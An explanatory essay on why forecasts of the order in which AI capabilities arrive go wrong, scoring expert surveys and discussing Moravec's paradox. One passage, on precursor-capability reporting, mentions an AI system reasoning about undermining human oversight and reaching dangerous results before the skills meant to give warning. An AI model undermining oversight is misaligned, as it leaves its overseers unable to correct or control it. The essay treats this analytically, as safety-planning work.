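# Why forecasts of the order in which AI capabilities arrive go wrong

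## What an ordering forecast claims and how to score it

Most public argument about forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns dates, especially the year machines will match human workers, but almost any set of dates also implies an order. Forecasters have expected robots to handle objects before computers handled language, and machines to take over routine work before creative work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers expected a machine to install the wiring in a new house about ten years before one solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

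An *ordering forecast* predicts which capabilities will arrive before which others, regardless of the dates. A *capability* is a kind of task that an AI system can do to a stated standard, and its *arrival* is the date some system first meets that standard. If two capabilities arrive in the opposite order from the forecast, the pair is an *inversion*.

### Dates, speeds and orders

A forecaster can get every date wrong and still get the order right, for example by expecting three capabilities in 10, 20 and 30 years when they arrive in years 2, 4 and 6. Another forecaster might expect three capabilities in 5, 10 and 15 years, only for them to arrive in years 15, 10 and 5, respectively. His average date of ten years is exactly right, but all three pairs are inverted. Anyone who used his forecast to decide what to prepare for first would have started with the capability that arrived last.

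The speed of progress is also separate from the order in which capabilities arrive. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of results from the AI testing organisation METR, provides one common measure of speed. METR times human experts on software tasks, then works out how long a task can be, in expert hours, before an AI system's predicted chance of success falls to 50%. That length, the time horizon, has grown exponentially since 2019. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. To say which domain will reach a given horizon first, a forecaster therefore needs to know their starting levels as well as their growth rates. If horizons doubled equally fast everywhere, a domain that started eight times lower would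 get there three doublings later.

### How developers train and test AI systems

Developers build today's general-purpose systems around a *model*, a large network of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of existing text, images or other data. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the error. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Individual abilities emerge from the data rather than being written in by hand, which is one reason developers find it hard to predict which will appear.

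*Reinforcement learning* usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and the procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Sometimes the score reflects which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers also use this stage to train models that write out intermediate steps before answering, which has helped most with problems that need long chains of reasoning.

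*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Training takes a very large amount of compute once, while running the finished model takes a much smaller amount each time someone uses it. The price of running the model on one task is the *inference cost*. According to Bengio and colleagues, progress for most of the past decade came largely from bigger training runs, but a growing share has recently come from later training stages and from letting models calculate for longer on each question. Longer calculation raises the inference cost, so a model can have a capability that costs more to use than anyone would pay.

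A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. It reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A report from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR reported a similar problem in May 2026, warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. High scores also tend to overstate practical usefulness, because test tasks leave out many of the complications of real work. A benchmark can therefore supply the date on which a system passed a particular test, but the forecaster may have meant a broader capability.

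### Four standards of arrival

The loosest standard is *feasible*. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it within a year, if it chose to. Nobody can observe feasibility directly. A successful demonstration proves that the task was feasible by that date, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't, since perhaps no laboratory tried.

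A capability counts as *demonstrated* when a system has done the task at least once. For some tasks, such as proving a theorem, one success is enough. Even then, the date can be hard to determine, because the first system with a given capability probably exists inside the company that built it before outsiders hear of it.

A forecast that a system will be *reliable* has to state the success rate it means. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently a system performs on each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser,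 Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. A system with 50% accuracy scores 1 if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, but 0 if it solves every task half the time. Across 15 models released over 24 months, the paper found that overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well a system predicts its own failures, had improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

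The last standard is *in use*, meaning that people depend on the capability in ordinary products or work. The delay before this point varies widely. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that the productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

Because these delays differ between tasks, changing the standard can reverse the order. In an invented example, an AI system first drives across a city unaided in year 3, and another first drafts a sound legal contract in year 5. Contract drafting reaches 95% acceptable work in year 7, but driving doesn't become safe enough for regulators until year 15. Robotaxis go into service in year 16, while law firms, worried about liability, wait until year 20 to use AI for contracts. A forecast that driving would come before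 contract drafting is correct if scored by first demonstration or by use, but wrong if scored by reliability.

A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct, as Sarma and colleagues point out, because one forecast is about capability and the other is about economic effects. Careful wording may not fully separate the two. Grace and colleagues instructed people to "Think feasibility, not adoption", but the forecast date for machines that can do every task was still about 70 years earlier than the date for machines that can do every occupation. They do not know why, though they suspect that some respondents were thinking about adoption when they answered about occupations.

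### Scoring an order

The *concordance index* is the share of comparable pairs that a forecast put in the right order. Medical statisticians use it to measure how well a model predicts which of two patients will die sooner. A perfect forecast scores 1, and coin flips would score about 0.5.

A pair of capabilities can be comparable even if one of them has not arrived yet. For patients, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, count a pair as usable if the two events happened at different times and somebody observed at least the earlier one. For AI, a pair counts if at least one of the two capabilities has arrived, since one that is still missing must come later. If neither has arrived, the scorer leaves the pair out.

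In a made-up example, someone expects capability A in 5 years, B in 10, C in 30 and D in 50. B arrives in year 6, D in year 10 and A in year 12, and C has not arrived. The four capabilities make six pairs.

| Pair | Expected first | Position in year 12 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B came in year 6, A in year 12 | inversion |
| A and C | A | A came in year 12, C is missing | right |
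| A and D | A | D came in year 10, A in year 12 | inversion |
| B and C | B | B came in year 6, C is missing | right |
| B and D | B | B came in year 6, D in year 10 | right |
| C and D | C | D came in year 10, C is missing | inversion |

Three of the six pairs are in the right order, so the index is 0.5, no better than chance. The forecaster was right to doubt C and to put B before D, but D, which she put last and 50 years away, arrived before both A and C.

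A forecast's score depends on when it is scored. In year 7, when only B has arrived, the same forecast has two of three comparable pairs right, an index of 0.67. In year 11, after D arrives, it has two of five right, an index of 0.4. In *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance*, a study of survival models, Otieno, Häggström and Eriksson (2026) warn that the usual form of the index runs too high when a large share of events has yet to happen. Lists of AI milestones are this kind of data, since many of the milestones have not been reached. Statisticians can correct for the bias with weights, or set a cut-off date and score only the pairs whose earlier event falls before it.

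A forecast that orders only a few capabilities can score well by luck. A random ordering of four capabilities, for example, has a one in six chance of getting at least five of the six pairs right. The index also counts all inversions equally, so reversing two capabilities that arrived a month apart lowers the score as much as reversing two that arrived decades apart.

Some forecasters give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a capability arrives by 2030. The usual measure of their accuracy is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

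### Why the order matters

Plans for AI safety depend more on the order in which capabilities arrive than on the dates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's plan, treats dates as highly uncertain and allows that progress could speed up sharply once AI systems automate research. The plan relies on approximate continuity, meaning no large jumps in general capability as compute and research effort gradually increase. Under that assumption, developers can find the flaws in their safety methods on weaker systems before stronger ones exist. But continuity in general capability does not determine which specific ability comes first, and a warning sign helps only if it appears before the danger.

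Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, make the assumption about order explicit. They want developers to report "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a dangerous capability requires, as soon as tests reveal them. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must first be able to hold tools, then use them precisely, then pick locks, so an observer who tracked these skills would have warning of the burglary. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes a standard list of such precursors to replace the differing danger thresholds that companies now set for themselves.

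Much depends on whether the dangerous capability requires the simpler skill. Pistillo and Stix observe that an AI system cannot reason about undermining other people's oversight unless it can first reason that other people can affect it, which is close to a logical truth. A thief, by contrast, doesn't need locksmithing if he can talk the guard into opening the door, and an AI system might likewise reach a dangerous result without the skills a human expert would have picked up on the way. The danger would then arrive before the skills that were expected to give warning of it. Even a correct order gives little protection if the danger follows within weeks, which is why Shah and colleagues also worry about acceleration.

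Researchers also do not yet know what to watch for in most cases. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports early-warning methods that passed three blind tests and cites one internal mechanism of language models with a known precursor. But it acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no identified precursor.

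## How expert predictions compare with what happened

The best evidence on whether experts can predict the order in which AI capabilities arrive comes from surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The group asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do each of dozens of specific tasks, and machines have since done enough of them that the predictions can be scored.

### Who answered and how the surveys combined the answers

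The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. It covered 32 tasks, but each respondent saw only a few, so some of the medians are based on few answers, such as 30 for folding laundry and 27 for writing a bestseller.

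In the much larger 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, a response rate of 15%. The survey covered 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. Industry researchers' share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents, so the results lean towards academic opinion. Respondents to both surveys estimated when a task would be feasible, meaning that a top laboratory could achieve it within a year.

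Each respondent gave three points on a curve. Half gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points using a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. They then averaged everyone's curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

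Averaging in this way makes the forecast dates later for tasks on which people disagree. The 2023 survey counted an answer of "never" as 100 million years, so the curve for anyone who gave that answer stays at practically zero for the whole period of interest. If a third of respondents say "never", the overall average reaches 50% only when the average among the other two thirds reaches 75%. A task that most people expect soon can therefore be ranked after one that everybody expects a little later. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting the curves and averaging them involve judgement calls.

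### The first scoring, in 2023

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 forecasts against what AI had done by February 2023. He used only the answers of people who had been asked for dates, and took the median respondent rather than an averaged curve. He counted a task as achieved if an AI system had publicly done it (the "demonstrated" standard). By his count, 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, though he said some verdicts were subjective and put the plausible range at 7 to 15.

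The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, somewhat better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. To check whether the experts had the overall speed right, Levermore calculated what they would have scored if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29). To test the order, he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, so that laundry might get the dates for poker, and the score worsened to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest.

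The real forecasts' advantage over the shuffled ones is smaller than the scores of 0.21 and 0.31 suggest, because he shuffled only once. His published table contains enough to work out the score of every possible shuffle. The average is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. A forecaster who knew that 10 of the 32 tasks would be achieved, but not which ones, could also have scored 0.21 by giving every task a 31% chance.

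The concordance index tests the order more directly. Levermore's verdicts give 220 comparable pairs, each with one task that machines had achieved and one that they had not yet achieved. The experts' medians put 105 pairs in the right order and 57 in the wrong order. In the other 58, both tasks had the same median. Counting these ties as half right, as is usual, gives an index of 0.61. Roughly 15% of random orders would do as well. So in early 2023 the predicted order looked somewhat better than chance, but 32 tasks were too few to rule out luck.

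Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster in writing and coding than the experts expected, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. He didn't know whether this pattern would continue.

### Where twelve of the tasks stand in December 2026

The table below follows twelve of the 2016 tasks to the present. It includes the robotics and mathematics tasks, which are the hardest tests of the forecasts, along with several language tasks and an early success in poker. The first column of numbers gives the medians Levermore used, which come from people who were asked for dates. The second gives the medians from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, who combined both forms of the question. Both columns are in years from 2016.

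| Task | Median, asked for dates | Median, both forms | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 3.6 | achieved by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 5.5 | 5.6 | good enough, but too slow |
| Handle telephone banking | 6 | 8.2 | unsettled |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 7 | 9.6 | achieved since February 2023 |
| Transcribe speech in noise | 10 | 7.8 | achieved by February 2023 |
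| Write simple Python code | 10 | 8.2 | achieved by February 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 8.4 | unsettled |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | 9.8 | achieved by February 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 10 | 11.8 | unsettled |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 33 | unsettled |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 35 | 33.8 | achieved since February 2023 |
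| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 43.4 | achieved since February 2023 |

A task counts as achieved only if someone has publicly demonstrated it as the survey worded it. Levermore's verdicts establish that four tasks were achieved early and that the other eight came later, if at all.

Three of those eight have clearly arrived since. School essays came first. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, earned the top grade on the American history exam that US pupils take for college credit, which includes essays. The next was the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates in which a typical entrant scores close to zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student got 90. The third was proving theorems. AI systems were producing results of publishable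 quality by 2026, the most famous being the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November. The survey's definition also required the machine to work "routinely and autonomously" and to choose its own theorems. That is a higher standard than one demonstration, but even on a strict reading AI has come much closer to it than a median of 50 years implied.

Laundry is the hardest case to judge. The survey's criterion was a machine that folds "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the company's home robot, Memo, attempted 785 folds in surroundings it had not been trained on and succeeded 99.1% of the time. The company's graders gave 98.3% of the finished folds at least four stars out of five. But the median garment took 2 minutes and 13 seconds, several times longer than a shop worker needs, and Sunday left socks and underwear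 out of the test.

Memo then went into 20 households, where it folded 1,860 items over several weeks and worked without remote operation for 99.8% of its working time, according to *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026). Robots get closer to human speed when the job is narrower. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French start-up Gobano Robotics that folded white towels in an industrial laundry for an 18-hour shift. The company says it succeeded 99.5% of the time, at 68% of a human worker's throughput.

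Robots fold clothes well enough to meet the forecast's standard for quality, but too slowly to meet its standard for speed. Taken literally, the forecast of five and a half years has not come true after ten. Someone who didn't care about speed would say it came true in 2026, after about twice the predicted time.

The other four tasks are hard to settle for different reasons:

- Telephone banking has to work "without annoying customers more than humans", so the verdict depends on how customers feel about it as well as on what the system can do.
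- A bestseller only has to be "good enough" for the list. An AI novel that nobody published could qualify, and a real bestseller might owe its sales to publicity.
- The LEGO task covers any set and forbids specialised hardware. A video of a robot building one set doesn't establish that.
- Robots have improved enormously at running. DeGeurin counts outsprinting Usain Bolt among their feats, but the survey specified five kilometres through city streets against the fastest human runners.

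### How well the predicted order did

Scoring the twelve tasks requires knowing only whether each arrived by February 2023, between then and December 2026, or not at all. The scoring compares two tasks only if they fall in different periods. The four unsettled tasks may or may not have arrived since 2023, so the ranges below cover all sixteen possible combinations.

| Medians used | Index in February 2023 | Index in December 2026, laundry not achieved | Index in December 2026, laundry achieved |
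|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for dates | 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.53 to 0.64 |
| Both forms of the question | 0.80 | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.80 |

If the laundry task is read literally, the predicted order has become less accurate since February 2023. At that time, the medians from people asked for dates scored 0.63 on these twelve tasks, about the same as their 0.61 on the full list of 32. They now do no better than chance on the twelve. The combined medians started much higher and have stayed above 0.5, but their score has also fallen.

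Mathematics accounts for most of the fall. The experts expected the Putnam competition and publishable theorems to come last, so each one, when it arrived, formed an inversion with every task that was still missing. If none of the four unsettled tasks has arrived, these two tasks account for 10 of the 12 inversions added since February 2023, and the school essay, which arrived before laundry and telephone banking, accounts for the other two.

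Ignoring the speed requirement in the laundry task raises the bottom of each range by about 0.08 and the top by more. Since one clause in one task can shift the ranges that much, differences of 0.05 or 0.1 between forecasts mean very little.

The index also depends on the choice of tasks. Two of these twelve are research or competition mathematics, and they are the only two in the full list of 32. An index over the full list would give them less weight and might well be higher. The researchers got part of the order right. They correctly predicted that AI would master poker early, and that transcribing speech and writing short programs would come before proving theorems. But they placed physical tasks too early and mathematics far too late.

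### House wiring and the Millennium problems

Researchers made new forecasts in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown how quickly language models were improving. They expected 33 of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. For the other six, Grace and colleagues report medians of 12 years for replicating a machine learning paper, 12 for working out the equations that govern a virtual world, 17 for installing the electrical wiring in a new house, 19 for researching and writing a good machine learning paper, 22 for proving publishable theorems, and 27 for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics.

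Three years later, AI has proved publishable theorems and a Millennium Prize problem, and no robot is known to have wired a house. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Of the three possible pairs of these tasks, only one came out in the predicted order, with publishable theorems before the Millennium-type problem, so the index for the three tasks is 0.33.

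This reversal of the predicted order is clearer than the one between laundry and theorems, because robots are not close to wiring a building. The task requires a machine to do the whole job from a one-sentence instruction and whatever information a human electrician would get. It would have to drill through studs, pull cable through walls and connect it safely, in a building it has never seen.

Whether the mathematics item has been met depends on its wording. The system gets a list of mathematical questions that have been open for a long time, for example the Millennium problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". A proof that a mathematician found while working with an AI does not qualify, because suggesting an approach, ruling out dead ends or noticing which partial result mattered all count as more input.

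There are two arguments for counting it anyway. First, respondents estimated when the task would be feasible, not when somebody would do it. If a collaboration can settle the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to believe that a leading laboratory would need more than another year to get a system to solve some long-standing problem alone. Second, the item doesn't require a Millennium problem, so a system could satisfy it with a less famous question from the list, as long as that question had been open for a long time. Neither argument is conclusive, since the humans in a collaboration may do the part that is hardest for machines. But together they make it reasonable to call the task feasible, even for someone who doesn't accept that it has been demonstrated.

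The choice of reading matters less for the order than it seems, because no robot has wired a house under either one. The predicted order would hold only if a robot did so before any AI solved such a problem entirely by itself. The two items are also equally strict, since the wiring must be done "without more input from humans" too.

### What the wording of a question does to the order

The form of a question can change a forecast by more than a decade. In 2023, people who were asked when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task gave dates that put it 17 years away. People who were asked how likely this was within fixed periods gave answers that put it 34 years away. The effect differs between tasks, so the form of the question can also change the predicted order. Levermore compared the two forms for ten of the 2016 tasks. Asking for probabilities gave a later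 forecast for five of them, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

Among the twelve tasks above, the predicted order of the school essay and the Python code depends on which answers are used. People asked for dates gave a median of 7 years for the essay and 10 for Python. When both forms of the question are combined, the medians are 9.6 years for the essay and 8.2 for Python. Machines wrote good Python first, so only the combined medians put this pair in the right order.

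Round numbers also make the predicted order less informative. Of the 32 medians from people asked for dates, 15 are exactly ten years. Many respondents seem to have used "ten years" to mean "not soon, but in the foreseeable future", so the medians give a LEGO robot and a hit song the same date. The combined medians did better in the comparison partly because they break most of these ties, and as of February 2023 mostly in the right order. The combined answers may contain more real knowledge about the order, or their success may be luck on a small number of tasks.

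The oddest result is that experts expected machines to be able to do every occupation about 70 years later than every task. In 2023 the median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do all the tasks should be able to do all the occupations, or be very close to it. The gap was even wider in the earlier surveys, with medians of 2061 and 2138 in 2016, and 2060 and 2164 in 2022.

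Confusion with adoption is one possible cause, but the questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption when they were asked about tasks, but not when they were asked about occupations. Before the occupations question, they had also answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Grace and colleagues also suggest that "occupation" may make people think of physical work in a way that "task" does not. If so, respondents who were asked about all tasks may have pictured desk work.

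The combined results can be inconsistent. The median forecast for machines outperforming humans at *every* task was 24 years away, three years earlier than the median for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, which is itself a task. The medians for the work of surgeons and AI researchers were later still. Different people answered the different questions, so perhaps no individual held contradictory beliefs, but the published list doesn't give a coherent forecast of the order in which capabilities will arrive.

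Comparisons within one block of questions are therefore safer than comparisons across blocks. House wiring, theorems and the Millennium-type problem were in the same list of tasks. The questions about them took the same two forms, and the answers were combined in the same way, so differences in wording can't easily explain why wiring came first in the forecasts.

### Professional forecasters and later panels

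As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, AI researchers are experts in AI rather than in forecasting, so good forecasters might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 partly to compare skilled forecasters with subject experts. Its participants included 88 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions, and 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks. They submitted forecasts and tried to change one another's minds through argument.

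One question was whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. The experts did better, but their forecast still wasn't much use to anyone who relied on it.

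A single question can't separate bad luck from bad judgement, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But luck is an unconvincing explanation here, because the surveys erred in the same direction. Researchers surveyed in 2016 thought the Putnam competition was 35 years away, and those surveyed in 2023 thought publishable theorems were 22 years away. Three groups, chosen in different ways and asked in different years, all expected mathematics to take much longer than it did. Averaging forecasts cancels errors only when people err in different directions, so pooling these groups would not have corrected the mistake.

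The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same experts new questions at regular intervals. In forecasts published in November 2025, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The panel was bolder about driverless cars, expecting them to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States by the end of 2030, up from about 0.3% in late 2024.

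The panel's forecasts put widespread driverless taxis ahead of AI substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem, which probably would not become more likely than not until some time in the 2030s. The Riemann hypothesis was proved a year after the forecasts appeared, while driverless cars still carry only a small share of passengers. LEAP's wording avoids the difficulty with the AI Impacts item, because "substantially help" covers a mathematician working with an AI.

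The pair is not a fair test of the panel's sense of order, though, because nobody asked the experts to rank the two, and it compares a first demonstration with widespread use. A Millennium problem needs only one success, while a fifth of all trips requires tens of thousands of cars, permission from regulators and willing passengers. A panel that expected widespread use to happen sooner must have thought that the mathematics was very hard. By late 2025, with the Olympiad results already public, it had less excuse for thinking so than the researchers of 2016.

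## Judging by what people find hard: Moravec's paradox and its critics

The survey respondents who expected a machine to wire a house before one solved a Millennium problem may have judged by what people find hard. Most adults could learn to wire a house, and almost nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI researchers have judged difficulty this way since the field began, and for nearly as long some of them have argued that the tasks people find easier tend to be harder for machines.

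### Chess and vision in the first decades

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. According to a history of the field cited by Muehlhauser (2016), the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected the principles behind great chess to explain human thought in general. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 40 years after Simon's prediction, but its skill at chess did not carry over to any other task.

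Vision looked like a smaller job. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) assigned summer workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build "a significant part of a visual system", though people often retell this as a plan to solve vision in one summer. Their program was supposed to pick out balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background in July, then cigarette packs, tools and cups in August. But computers did not become good at naming everyday objects until about 2012, some 15 years after they had mastered chess.

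A few people at the time had a better sense of the order. In 1960 Simon made his most ridiculed forecast, that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that long calculations were easy for computers and pattern recognition was unusually difficult. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1962 that the baby had taken billions of years to evolve, with only a million of those years going into its human form, so the main problem was to build something with the intelligence of a small lizard. He thought the rest would follow quickly, perhaps by 1978.

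### Moravec's observation and his own forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, generalised the point in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is now known as *Moravec's paradox*. The paper *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes a passage in which he recalled that some creators of successful reasoning programs had seemed to blame the poor results in robotics on the abilities of the people who chose the field.

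In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) roughly estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving. In the early 1970s, reasoning programs had performed about as well as first-year university students, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

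Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly. People don't notice how good they are at seeing and moving because everybody is, and they overrate their reasoning because, before computers, they had nothing better to compare it with.

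Moravec nevertheless expected robots to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients between 2000 and 2010, once they had computers about a thousand times faster. He expected conventional reasoning programs to be well beyond human level about 40 years after he wrote, around 2031. But AI reached research mathematics by 2026, when home robots were still slow at folding laundry. So even Moravec put household robots too early relative to reasoning. The paradox describes the gap between the two at one moment, and a forecaster still has to guess how fast each will improve.

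### Erdil's version

Erdil (2024) rebuilt the evolutionary explanation and derived a forecasting rule from it in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends.

The argument begins with the size of the genome. Moravec wrote that the brain's sensory and motor regions encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". But the brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times smaller. (Three billion letters at two bits each would be 750 megabytes, but that hardly changes the argument.) Evolution therefore can't have written the connections into the genome. It could tune only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the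 rest after birth.

Erdil then asks why AI systems are not already better than people at everything. By his estimates, the leading systems use at least as much compute as a brain and learn from far more data. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they should be better at every task, so the brain must have better methods for some tasks. The brain's methods are not better for all tasks, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them.

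He expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that are both old and important for survival and reproduction, such as vision and control of the body. Basic communication is old, but an animal that communicates well gains little if the others communicate badly. The reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too recent for evolution to have improved it much.

Erdil argues that these skills look easy because people differ little in abilities that evolution has heavily optimised. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's for genetic reasons, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, or of the person judging. They therefore think chess is harder than language, and language harder than controlling one's muscles, when the true order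 is the reverse.

From this he derives his rule: the larger the gap between the median person and the best people, given equal training time, the earlier AI should automate the task. He also expects a task to fall earlier if AI systems can learn from much more data on it than a person meets in a lifetime. Applying both ideas, he put four kinds of work near the front:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
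- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely.

He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate because it requires dexterity. He did not think working in person was enough to protect a job, since teachers and pharmacists also work in person but need little dexterity.

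### Problems with measuring the gap

The rule gives the right answer for house wiring and the Riemann hypothesis. After the same apprenticeship, the best electrician might wire a house two or three times as fast as an ordinary one, while most people could not prove an important theorem after any amount of training. But this comparison measures electricians by speed and mathematicians by whether they succeed at all.

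Readers who commented on Erdil's essay ran into the same difficulty. One objected that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast, however long they trained. Another replied that the best runners finish a marathon in about two hours and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk it in about nine, only 4.5 times as long, whereas an ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long to think still couldn't beat a champion. However, the walker would never beat the champion runner either. The gap in running is as large as the gap in chess when measured by wins, but modest when measured by time. Erdil gives no common unit, so anyone applying the rule has some freedom to choose the answer. He calls the rule one signal among many and admits that it doesn't always work well.

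Schaal (2025) tried to apply the theory to the whole economy in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*. He had three AI models rate more than 19,000 work tasks from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, on how much human performance varies, how much knowledge is hard to put into words, how much data exists, and how large the brain's advantage is. When he averaged the four ratings, management, technical and scientific jobs were among the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs were among the least, with power-line installers close to the bottom.

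That agrees with Erdil's list, but it is weak evidence that the list is right, because the models rated descriptions of tasks and did not attempt the tasks. Schaal also notes that his instructions used software debugging as an example of a task with abundant data, which may have pushed software jobs up the ranking. He showed that the theory can be turned into a ranking of thousands of tasks, which can be tested against future events.

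### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox and that its supporters rely on selected examples. He imagines a chart of all tasks, with human difficulty on one axis and AI difficulty on the other. Many tasks are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or deciphering lost scripts. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind, because there is nothing left to do on the first and no progress on the second. They talk instead about tasks such as football, which is easy for people but hard for robots, and searching the web, which is hard for people but easy for AI.

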